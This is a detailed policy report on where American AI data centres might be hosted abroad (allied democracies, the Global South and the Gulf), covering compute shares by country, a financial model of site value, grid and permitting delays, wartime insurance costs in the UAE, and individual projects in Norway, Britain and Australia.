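# Where to host AI data centres abroad: allied democracies, the Global South and the Gulf

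## What is being placed abroad, and who decides

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI models. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep most of them in the United States, but they also build in Europe, Asia and the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia for data centres that would serve frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Less than a year later Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Possible hosts differ in how fast they can supply power, how safe the buildings are, what their laws allow and how close their ties to China are.

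Computing equipment accounts for about 80 percent of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators make up the rest. A site can also hold proprietary software, training data and model weights, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is enough to copy the model.

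Companies state the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), because the power supply limits how many chips it can run. In December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW. At that rate, 100 MW can power somewhat under 50,000 chips, though the number varies with the chip model and the cooling. A 100 MW site is large, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues no longer consider it big enough for frontier training. The largest planned sites are measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a nuclear power plant, and a 5 GW cluster would use more power than London does on average.

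### Three kinds of work

The chips' purpose matters as much as their number. Frontier training, which builds the newest models, can keep many thousands of chips exchanging results for months. The chips need very fast links to each other, but no customer is waiting for an answer, so the data centre can be anywhere with enough power.

Developers also run models internally, to test them before release or to have them write code and carry out experiments. This inference for research (inference means running a trained model) can also happen almost anywhere, because only the developer's staff use it.

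Inference for customers means answering requests from the public and from businesses. Brookings considers this work better placed near users because it is sensitive to latency, the delay while a request and its answer travel over the network. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think latency matters little for most AI use today, though it may come to matter for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Both can be right, because distance adds only a fraction of a second. Someone who already waits several seconds for a chatbot's reply hardly notices that, but a robot arm cannot wait that long. For now, then, most of the work that has to be done near users is kept there by law.

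The most valuable weights are where developers train models and run them for research, because those machines hold models that nobody outside the company has seen. Customer inference spreads the risk more widely, because every site that serves a model needs a working copy of its weights. A company that serves its best public model from ten countries has to guard copies in all ten. Those copies lose value as newer models replace them, but on the day of release they may be very close to the frontier.

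How computing will divide between training and inference is uncertain, and the split affects how much of it has to go abroad. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says AI's energy use has already shifted decisively towards inference, while McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and the research organisation Epoch AI found the trend unclear in August 2025, since higher demand might also lead developers to train larger models. Brookings presents all three views without choosing between them.

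### Where the chips are now

Estimates of who hosts the world's compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, use two methods. The older one adds up known clusters, groups of chips that work as one machine. Using this method, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States in May 2025 and 15 percent in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's share at 14 percent for 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. This method misses undisclosed clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, advises treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

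The newer method tracks the chips themselves. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which joins processor and memory, so customs records show much about where they go next. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of domestic production. It estimated in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same count, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

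That leaves about 18 percent of the compute for every other country. India has 1.6 percent, according to an October 2026 Hindi-language explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together have less computing power than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI counted more than 60 of these largest sites running or under construction in July 2026, most of them American and three Chinese.

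Demand for power could change this map. The AI chips Epoch AI had counted by January 2026 needed over 10 GW, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI forecasts demand of more than 100 GW worldwide in 2030, a figure Phillips-Robins and colleagues adopt.

That forecast is on the high side. The IEA expects all data centres, including those not used for AI, to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, ABP Live reports. That is an average of about 108 GW, roughly what Epoch AI expects from AI alone. Chips do not run at full power all year, which explains some of the gap between the two forecasts, but probably not all of it.

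Even a lower figure would strain the US power supply. If the country kept three-quarters of 100 GW at home, it would need 75 GW for AI by 2030. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the country added only about 50 GW of round-the-clock generating capacity between 2000 and 2023.

### Why firms look abroad

The American grid is slow to take on new supply. In 2023 a new power source took five years on average to connect, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Among larger projects in 2024, the median wait for approval was thirty months, and reaching commercial operation took another thirty-five. Large transformers, which the grid needs to expand, have delivery times of more than two years in North America.

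Developers get round the queue by generating electricity on site (behind-the-meter power). Elon Musk's xAI, for example, uses roughly 460 MW of gas turbines at its Colossus site in Tennessee. This has worked well enough that big American projects still start up faster than those in almost any other country, but it may not keep working. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold out through 2028, and they doubt that on-site gas can power sites that need several gigawatts.

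Local opposition is harder to forecast. Residents object to data centres' electricity and water use, the few jobs they bring and their effect on power bills. Some counties already have moratoriums on new construction, and Brookings reports bipartisan bills for statewide ones. Legislators have proposed measures to block data centres in Virginia, the traditional centre of the industry, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, where light regulation used to attract developers. Until now, a developer who met resistance in one state could move to another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the broadest bans are unlikely to pass, but each state that blocks construction leaves developers with fewer alternatives.

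Foreign law would push some data centres abroad even if the United States had unlimited electricity. China, Russia and Türkiye require companies to store certain kinds of data inside the country, and India and the UAE have adopted or tightened similar rules. Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, a brief for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, writes that cloud companies must then build locally or give up the market. She adds that such rules can backfire in a small country, where a company may well give up the market.

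These rules also limit how well one regional hub can serve customers in other countries. A data centre in the UAE helps a company comply with the UAE's own rules, but it would not help a customer whose data must stay in India. Phillips-Robins and colleagues overstate this limit when they write that data centres in the Gulf do not solve data-sovereignty requirements anywhere.

Money is also a factor, because several frontier developers depend on private capital. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have invested in AI infrastructure, and Brookings counts this capital among the Gulf's advantages, alongside cheap energy and permissive rules on siting. Gulf funds also invest outside the region. MGX, an Emirati investment fund, is backing a joint venture with France of more than $30 billion for AI data centres.

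It is still uncertain how strong these pressures are. The American share of new chips rose in the first half of 2026, when it should have fallen if constraints in the United States were already driving compute out of the country. But chips delivered this year go into buildings that companies began planning a year or more ago, so a slowdown in approvals today would not yet affect that share.

### Location, ownership, operation and use

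When a newspaper reports that a country "has" a certain amount of compute, it may be referring to where the chips are, who owns them, who operates them or who uses them. The location determines whose permits, courts and taxes apply, and which armies can reach the building. The owner paid for the chips and can sell them, though a different company may own the building. The operator runs the machines and controls access to them. The user rents computing time over a network, often from another country.

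Where compute is located is easily confused with who owns it. The 72 percent above is compute located in the United States. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The two figures are similar, but an Amazon server in Mumbai counts only towards the second. All five companies are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies.

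Ownership, in turn, is a poor guide to use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use to train and run their models. Location is a poor guide too, because many large systems are open to remote customers through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. A government that wants to know who is using the chips on its territory, or whether a rival power is, needs the operator's customer records.

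A host country's position is weaker than the size of the data centre suggests. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare what companies do with what countries host across the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in that chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. They point out that neither being home to the companies nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control.

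Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar point about a Microsoft data centre in Kenya, which would still depend on foreign chips and software updates, and whose models Kenya would not control. But they think physical presence gives a host country some bargaining power. The host can tax the operator, inspect the site, insist on local partners and require that data stay in the country, and a company that has already invested there finds it hard to leave.

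### Who decides

Several parties share the choice of site. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, decides which of its models may run in each country. A cloud company usually finds the land and power and buys the chips, and it will want other customers there too. Epoch AI found in 2026 that a lot of the world's AI compute goes to others besides the leading developers.

The chip seller decides who gets scarce hardware first. In most cases that is Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves, so each is both the chip seller and the cloud company.

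Two governments then have a say. The exporting government, which is the US for nearly all of these chips, can refuse a licence or change the rules. In December 2025, for example, Trump reversed the ban on selling Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most advanced AI chip, to China. The host government controls land, permits and often electricity. In the UAE, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas a developer in the US has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local councils, any of which can cause delay.

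The hosts fall into three rough groups. Allied democracies have elected governments and close security ties to the United States: Canada, the United Kingdom, most of the European Union, Norway, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Gulf states, chiefly the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are rich monarchies that work closely with the United States, keep ties with China that worry American officials, and lie within striking range of Iran.

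India fits two of these groups. It is a democracy, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues include it in the coalition they want the United States to lead, largely because of its electricity output. India generates about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year, and adding it puts the coalition well ahead of China in power generation. But India has no defence treaty with the United States, and its builders face the land disputes and delays in building transmission lines that are common in poorer countries, so its project records belong with those of the Global South.

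Israel is also hard to classify. Its system of government and security ties put it among the allied democracies, but it is within range of Iranian missiles, as the Gulf states are. Claims about the safety of data centres in Canada or Finland therefore do not apply to it.

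## Financial models: what makes a location pay

Companies do not publish the calculations behind their choice of country. The most detailed public substitute is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for their Carnegie Endowment paper of June 2026. It estimates what the same 100 MW data centre would be worth to a hyperscaler in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They conclude that speed matters most and that electricity prices and tax breaks matter considerably less. Their figures support this well for the United States but less well for some of the other countries.

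### How the model works

The example is a new data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its owner pays for it out of profits instead of borrowing, and runs it for twelve years. The chips last four years, so the owner buys them three times but builds the data centre once.

The life-cycle value is everything the site earns minus everything it costs, with later money counting for less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain the steps in words. As a formula, they come to:

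V = Σ (Rₜ − Oₜ − Tₜ − Kₜ) / 1.06ᵗ + 8E / 1.06ᴺ

For each year t, R is revenue, O is operating cost (electricity, maintenance and staff), T is tax, and K is spending on chips, buildings and equipment. The 1.06 reflects a discount rate of 6 percent a year after inflation, an estimate of the big technology companies' cost of capital. A dollar that arrives a year from now counts as about 94 cents, and a dollar in twelve years as about 50 cents.

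The last part of the formula is the terminal value, an estimate of what the site is still worth when its twelve years end, in year N. E is the site's average yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and the multiple of eight is an assumption. Each $1 billion of average earnings adds about $4 billion to the result. The whole American site is worth only about $10 billion, so a good part of its value could depend on a guess about conditions around 2040.

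The owner rents out each chip for $10 an hour at first, a little less than the lowest on-demand price in May 2026, and keeps the chips in use 70 percent of the time. That brings in nearly $200 million a month once the site reaches full capacity, which implies a little under 40,000 chips. Rental prices fall as newer chips come out, and monthly revenue could drop to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the old chips.

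The basic capital cost comes from Epoch AI, and the differences in construction costs between countries come from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. Operating and on-site power costs come from equity and industry research. In the model, each country has its own tax rate and depreciation rules, but revenue is the same everywhere.

### What a year's delay costs

A year's delay takes $543 million off the value of the American site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues round to $550 million, or 5.5 percent. The loss is small for a site that could earn nearly $200 million a month because the model assumes that revenue and spending both come a year later. Moving every payment back by one year means dividing the total by 1.06, which removes 5.7 percent.

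So the headline figure is little more than the discount rate. A company whose capital costs 10 percent a year would lose about 9 percent of the value from the same delay. This matters for developers that rely on outside investors, because their capital usually costs more than Google's.

A real delay can also cost more than the formula predicts. Chips normally arrive at the end of construction, so a late building ties up little money today. But if companies sign long-term contracts with fixed delivery dates, the chips could sit in a warehouse waiting for power, and a year there would use up about a quarter of a four-year working life. A company that trains its own models also loses research time, and perhaps customers, while a competitor's site is already running. Borrowers also accumulate interest, and their lenders may try to renegotiate the loan.

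The table compares a year's delay with other changes to the American site. The last column shows each loss divided by $45 million, the average monthly cost of that delay.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| First operation one year later | $543 million | 12 months |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 9.7 months |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million | 7.5 months |
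| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | 3.8 months |
| Turbines for on-site power cost twice as much | $168 million | 3.7 months |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million | 1.3 months |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million | 1.3 months |

The conversion is rough because the model discounts by whole years. A six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a full year's delay. In some cases an extra month's delay raises the value, because it moves the chip purchase into the next year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it does not change the results much.

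The price of electricity matters less than people expect because the chips earn so much. At the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed for the United States, running 100 MW around the clock costs about $66 million a year, compared with initial annual revenue of more than $2 billion. Electricity's share of revenue rises as the chips age and earn less, but it generally stays below 10 percent. One Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", but he meant getting power at all, whatever the price.

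But the table's ranking depends on the size of the change tested. Doubling the electricity price is a big shock for an American site, while industrial electricity in Britain already costs about three times as much as in the United States. If each increase equal to the American price takes $441 million off the value of the American site, British prices would take off about $880 million. Building at Britain's pace, about ten months slower than America's, would take off about $450 million. A large data centre may negotiate a better price than the average factory, but expensive power could well be a bigger handicap for Britain than slow approvals, the reverse of the paper's general conclusion.

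### Why cheap land and labour count for little

Chips and servers cost about the same everywhere, and they make up most of the initial investment. Their share is 80 percent in the Bank of America research and about 70 percent in the Epoch AI breakdown that the model uses. Bank of America expects it to reach 84 percent with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. A country where everything else cost a fifth less would therefore save a developer 4 to 6 percent of the initial investment. This advantage shrinks over twelve years, because the owner buys two more sets of chips at world prices.

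Land costs even less. A 100 MW site needs at most about 250 acres, which would cost $61 million at the American average of $244,000 an acre for data centre land, or about 1 percent of the capital cost. Land that already has a power connection sells for much more, but the premium is for the electricity supply. Permit fees are lower still, though waiting for a permit can be expensive.

Construction and labour are much cheaper in India than in the United States, yet the Indian site is worth less because it takes longer to open. Subsidies also do little to raise a site's value, since a grant towards the building covers only a small part of the cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to focus on speeding up approvals and grid connections rather than put public money into an industry that already has plenty.

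### How long each country takes

Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure time to power from a project's approval to its first working chips. They exclude the search for a site and the early permits, which outside firms often handle and rarely disclose. Reaching the full 100 MW takes another year in every country. The estimates describe favourable places within each country, so the American figure reflects Texas more than California.

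| Country | Months to first operation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| UAE (before the war) | 22 | 1 |
| United States | 24 | 2 |
| Finland, Canada | about 24 to 36 | 3 and 4 |
| India | about 24 to 36 | 5 |
| France, Australia | about 24 to 36 | 6 to 9 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 6 to 9 |
| South Korea | 40 | 6 to 9 |
| Germany | 42 | 10 |

Each figure is the average of two estimates, one for a developer that waits for the grid and one for a developer that starts with gas turbines or engines on site and connects to the grid later. For the United States, the two estimates are 30 and 18 months.

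The American numbers are based on 23 large projects that Epoch AI tracks. Excluding three with no start date, projects with on-site power took thirteen months on average and projects on the grid took twenty-five. Phillips-Robins and colleagues added five months to each average as a cautious judgement, because queues have grown since the early projects and Epoch AI's list may favour unusually fast ones. One such fast project was xAI's first Colossus site, which ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

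The estimates for other countries are based on far fewer projects. The 39-month estimate for the Indian grid relies mostly on two sites in Mumbai and Chennai owned by the data-centre company Colt, each with a timeline of about three and a half years. These timelines depend heavily on the starting point. Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of six years for Colt's Mumbai data centre, from the purchase of the land to opening.

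The estimate for the UAE depends largely on a single unfinished project, Stargate UAE, announced in mid-2025. Epoch AI expects the project's 1.4 GW first phase to be complete by January 2028, or in the third quarter of 2027 if things go well. The UAE therefore ranks as the fastest country in the table because of a forecast that predates any effect of the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their American estimates and moderate to low confidence in the others.

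### Grid queues and on-site power

Most of the differences in the table come from the grid. In Britain, some projects have waited ten years or more for additional power, although the government has begun to reform the connection queue. A connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of the country. Germany has one of the most congested grids in Europe, and some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium. The many ordinary cloud data centres around Frankfurt have used up capacity that AI sites now need.

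In South Korea, more than half of recent grid upgrades have run late. One major line, from the east coast to the region around Seoul, is eight years behind its original date of 2019. Lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes can add years. American grid builders completed an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

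An American developer that generates its own power instead of waiting for a grid connection needs one to two years to obtain the equipment, and can start up a year or more earlier. Turbines of about 50 MW and above now take two to three years or longer to arrive. Smaller ones arrive sooner but are also getting scarce. Fuel cells take only three to four months and pollute less, but they cost considerably more.

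The price of gas has little effect. Doubling it costs the American site $20 million, about one-eighth as much as doubling the turbine price. A site that makes its own electricity also needs spare generators and often batteries, because it has no grid to fall back on. Most operators therefore plan to switch to the grid when they can. Emissions are another reason to switch. A gas plant that Google is building for a Texas data centre could release more carbon dioxide in a year than San Francisco does.

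On-site power accounts for a large part of the American lead in speed, but the United States has other advantages too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American project that waits for the grid takes 30 months, a year less than the German average and four months less than the British one. These estimates suggest a milder effect than their statement that American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power.

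### How easily the ranking changes

The UAE ranks first because its site is worth 3.5 percent more than the American one. The United States would take first place if its projects sped up by nine months, and would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they slowed down by a year. India, now fifth, would rise to second if it built a year faster.

These reversals are possible because sites in the leading countries are so close in value. A year's delay lowers the American site's value by about 5.5 percent, which is enough to put it behind India, so India trails the United States by at most that much. The top five therefore all lie within about 9 percent of each other. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, because costs stay the same and nearly all the extra money is profit. A slightly better contract with a customer could be worth as much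 as moving from the fifth-best country to the best.

This makes the assumption of equal revenue in every country important. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested it by comparing what Google and Amazon charged for an older generation of Nvidia chips in January 2026. Prices in most of the ten countries were within a 10 percent band, but in South Korea they were 23 percent higher. If that difference lasted and the effect were proportional, the value of a South Korean site would rise by almost 40 percent, probably enough to move it from the lower half of the ranking to the top. The high prices may not last, since new data centres would bring them down.

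Whether local prices matter depends on how a company uses its chips. A company that uses them for training gets the same benefit in Seoul as in Texas, but one that serves customers whose data must stay in South Korea can charge South Korean prices. The ranking therefore works best for training and internal research, and is a poor guide to where a cloud company should put servers for local customers.

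India has announced a tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centres that, in an optimistic case, could lift it above the United States in the ranking. The model uses the normal corporate rate because the holiday had not taken effect when the paper came out. American companies would still owe American tax on their worldwide profits, and their savings would depend on how they arranged their operations.

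### The UAE in wartime

The ranking that puts the UAE first reflects peacetime conditions. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against several Gulf countries, hitting Amazon data centres among other targets. The fighting also disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which receive building materials. Some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on working in person, and engineers may now expect hazard pay.

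Phillips-Robins and colleagues added two war scenarios, which they call highly uncertain. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 10 percent more, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. The Emirati site is then worth 1.7 percent less than the American one. In a prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 20 percent more, and insurance costs 1 percent a year. The Emirati site is then worth 7.8 percent less than the American one and ranks sixth.

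Delay accounts for only part of the UAE's fall in the ranking. An 18-month delay alone would leave it fourth, while a one-year delay combined with the additional costs would leave it sixth. The result therefore depends heavily on the price of insurance, and actual quotes were much higher than either scenario allows for.

A $100 million policy against war and terrorism in the Gulf cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million in early April 2026, according to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*. The new price is 5 percent of the insured value, five times the rate in the prolonged-war scenario and ten times the rate in the short one. (Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite the same quote as a nineteen-fold increase, but it is twenty-fold.) At about the same time, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings gave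 a higher figure for Gulf real estate, putting war cover at 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, compared with well under 1 percent in peacetime, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*.

The two scenarios look more reasonable as averages over the life of the site. If an owner paid 5 percent during the war and the old 0.25 percent in all other years, an average of 1 percent would mean just under two years of wartime prices in twelve, and an average of 0.5 percent would mean seven or eight months. So the short scenario fits a conflict whose effects on insurance fade within a year. Khaleej Times' *UAE, GCC see surge in demand for war-related insurance after regional conflict* (2026) shows that insurance executives in the UAE were still reporting higher premiums in mid-May, eleven weeks into the conflict.

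Insurance prices that stayed high would cost the project far more than either scenario. If $61 million of land is about 1 percent of the capital cost, the whole site costs about $6 billion, and insuring all of it at 5 percent would cost $300 million a year. Two years would cost about $550 million in present value, as much as a year's delay. Twelve years would cost about $2.5 billion before tax relief, a quarter of the value of the site. But a project that starts now would not pay the full premium until the end of construction, when the chips that make up most of its value arrive.

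In practice no owner could have bought that much cover. Peiser told Hoffman that before the war a developer could insure a single data centre for up to $3 billion, half the cost of a $6 billion site. Insurers lowered their limits after the fighting began, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Standard commercial policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of a $6 billion site would have to bear at least half of a total loss.

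Ordinary insurance has moved the other way. By July 2026, Aon was offering each client up to $5 billion of cover for construction, property damage and interrupted business at data centres (Tarre, 2026, *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion*). That is still not enough for the largest sites. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. Owners of the largest sites therefore already carry much of the risk themselves, in Texas as well as Abu Dhabi.

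A company as rich as Microsoft can go without war insurance, saving the premium but bearing the expected losses itself. A developer that borrows for construction has less choice, because its lenders will want to know who pays if a drone hits the building. The model assumes an owner that pays in cash, so it understates the Gulf's insurance problem for smaller, debt-financed companies.

### A second study of the UAE

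In *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimated that building and running a 100 MW data centre would cost a similar amount in the United States and the UAE. The UAE has cheaper buildings and quicker permits, while the United States has an established data-centre industry, a more favourable natural environment and cheaper energy. The energy finding contradicts the usual view, shared by Brookings, that cheap energy is one of the Gulf's attractions.

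Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite this study to support their view that the UAE has no large cost advantage, but the two studies reach different conclusions about which country is the better location. GovAI left out the time needed to connect a very large site to the grid, partly for lack of data. Time is the main variable in the Carnegie model, which ranks the UAE first.

The UAE is only two months faster than the United States, which is worth about 1 percent under simple discounting, but its lead is 3.5 percent. The rest may come from lower taxes, cheaper construction or the model's use of whole years. The studies may therefore disagree about cost more than the Carnegie paper suggests.

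Neither had records that could settle the question, because nobody had built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the UAE at the time of GovAI's study. If its estimate is roughly right, American companies must have other reasons to go there. GovAI suggests subsidies, a hope that costs will fall, business deals that come with the investment, and a wish for an alternative if projects at home run late. Any of these could justify building there even if the site itself earned slightly less than one in Texas.

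### Countries and risks outside the model

The ranking of ten countries leaves out several important hosts, including Saudi Arabia, Japan and Norway, and covers no country in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America. India is the only lower-cost Global South country included, and its results are a poor guide to places such as Malaysia or Brazil, which have different grids and land rules.

The example site is also too small for frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the finances of a 1 GW site are similar, because the cost of chips and most of the building grows in proportion to size. That is plausible for costs, but construction times may differ. A developer can often find 100 MW of spare grid capacity or enough small turbines. Finding ten times as much in one place is harder, and the difficulty probably varies by country, so the ranking for training sites could be quite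 different.

The discount rate raises a similar problem. The model uses the same 6 percent, a big technology company's cost of capital, for Finland and the UAE. Investors often ask for a higher return where war or a sudden change of law is more likely. A higher rate for risky countries would lower their place in the ranking, even in years without such events.

The formula omits losses from the theft of model weights, the seizure of a site by its host government, and the diversion of chips to buyers barred from having them. The margins are so thin that even a small chance of such a loss would matter. A one-in-thirty chance of losing the whole site at the outset would cancel the UAE's 3.5 percent lead. Stolen weights could cost the developer more than the building and everything in it, and the harm to national security would not show up in any company's accounts.

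The model also omits export licences. A host country with cheap power and fast permits still has to wait if the US government takes months to approve its chips. On the model's figures, each month of delay would cost a 100 MW site about $45 million.

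## Project records: allied democracies

The Carnegie model ranks Finland and Canada just behind the United States, but companies have so far built little AI capacity in allied countries. Euronews (2026) counts 529 data centres in Germany, 523 in Britain, 337 in Canada, 322 in France, 314 in Australia and 222 in Japan. These counts are misleading because they include ordinary data centres for websites, email and company records, and count a small one the same as a large one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no public evidence that South Korea, Italy or Australia had a major cluster of AI chips in operation in June 2026.

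Using satellite images and permits, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW and that Stargate Abilene has 824 MW, about four times what Abilene was running at the end of 2025. By comparison, a new AI building at Øvrebø in southern Norway has 42 MW, and one in Melbourne has 41 MW.

The Melbourne site belongs to Firmus, an Australian neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips). Epoch AI estimates, in records that Globaia (2026) republished in September, that the site's 18,400 Nvidia chips started running in August 2026. The site is an early stage of Project Southgate, a plan for 1.6 GW in Australia. Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at about $1.6 billion, so the full plan would cost around $60 billion.

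Firmus may struggle to raise that. In October it dropped its plan to list on the stock market, blaming market conditions, and it had already ended its partnership with the data-centre company CDC on Southgate, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*, a Russian trade report. The share offer had drawn too little support at the price Firmus wanted. Firmus now hopes to raise the money privately.

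### OpenAI's plans for Norway and Britain

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 with Nscale, a British AI cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The site near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, was supposed to have 230 MW and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and to grow to 520 MW later. In April 2026 Microsoft took the capacity instead. It will rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there from 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026).

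OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead" in Norway and would get its computing power there through Microsoft. It therefore has no lease of its own from Nscale. In September, the Norwegian report *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still named OpenAI as the customer.

Construction continued under the new tenant. Five lenders committed $790 million in May and offered another $790 million for a further 115 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026). The first loan pays for 108 MW, according to *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised Nscale.

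No building at Narvik was running on 5 July 2026, the date of the latest satellite image in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*. Epoch AI expects two buildings totalling 92 MW to be fully operating by the end of the year. Fenstad reports that the building contractor, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW and plans to finish them in 2027. Epoch AI and Hent may be counting different buildings, but on either schedule Narvik will miss its original target of 230 MW by the end of 2026.

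Stargate UK has made less progress. OpenAI announced it with Nscale and Nvidia in September 2025, around the time of Trump's state visit, and paused it on 9 April 2026, citing the regulatory environment and energy prices. OpenAI had not visited a key site before announcing the project, according to a Guardian investigation (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, July 2026). By October, OpenAI had not taken the Nvidia chips it had lined up, though it said it was still exploring the project, according to IBTimes UK (*Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*, 2026).

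Neither announcement committed OpenAI to much. The Narvik project continued without OpenAI because Nscale had land, cheap power and willing lenders. In London, Google has reportedly agreed to rent capacity at another Nscale site. A developer joining or leaving a project is therefore weak evidence of whether it will open, and access to electricity is a better guide.

### A fast site and a slow one

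Bulk Infrastructure, the company behind the Øvrebø site, had begun construction by 23 January 2024. A satellite image from 27 July 2025 shows a building that appears to be in operation, and CoreWeave, an American neocloud, had expected its chips to be running in Norway that summer. Going from construction to operation took about eighteen months, though it could have been somewhat longer or shorter because work may have begun before 23 January 2024 and the chips may have started running before the July image.

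No stage of the Øvrebø project seems to have caused a long wait. Bulk described the building as its next 42 MW facility in an expansion plan, so the company probably already had the land and the grid connection.

Narvik has taken longer than Øvrebø, but the extra time went into preparing the site. Crews were clearing land by July 2023 and were still preparing the ground two years later. Construction of the first building began in August 2025. If it opens at the end of 2026, as Epoch AI expects, it will have taken about seventeen months to build, almost the same as Øvrebø.

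Britain's slow project is a 50 MW data centre that Nscale planned for Microsoft in Loughton, a town on the edge of London. The dates below come from IBTimes UK, TechRadar's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* and National Technology News' *Nscale raises $790m for AI datacentre buildout in Norway*.

| Date | What happened at Loughton |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft and Nscale announce a site with 23,040 Nvidia chips, to open by the end of 2026 |
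| March 2026 | News emerges that the plot is still a scaffolding yard |
| By May 2026 | Nscale has applied for planning permission, after questions from the Guardian, and the opening moves to the second quarter of 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | The district council approves the project |
| By October 2026 | Grid officials expect no electricity before the 2030s, and Microsoft ends its contract |

The late planning application delayed Nscale by about six months. Waiting for a grid connection would add at least another two and a half years. Nscale has reportedly talked to Bloom Energy about fuel cells, which would let it start without a grid connection. It says it remains committed to the site.

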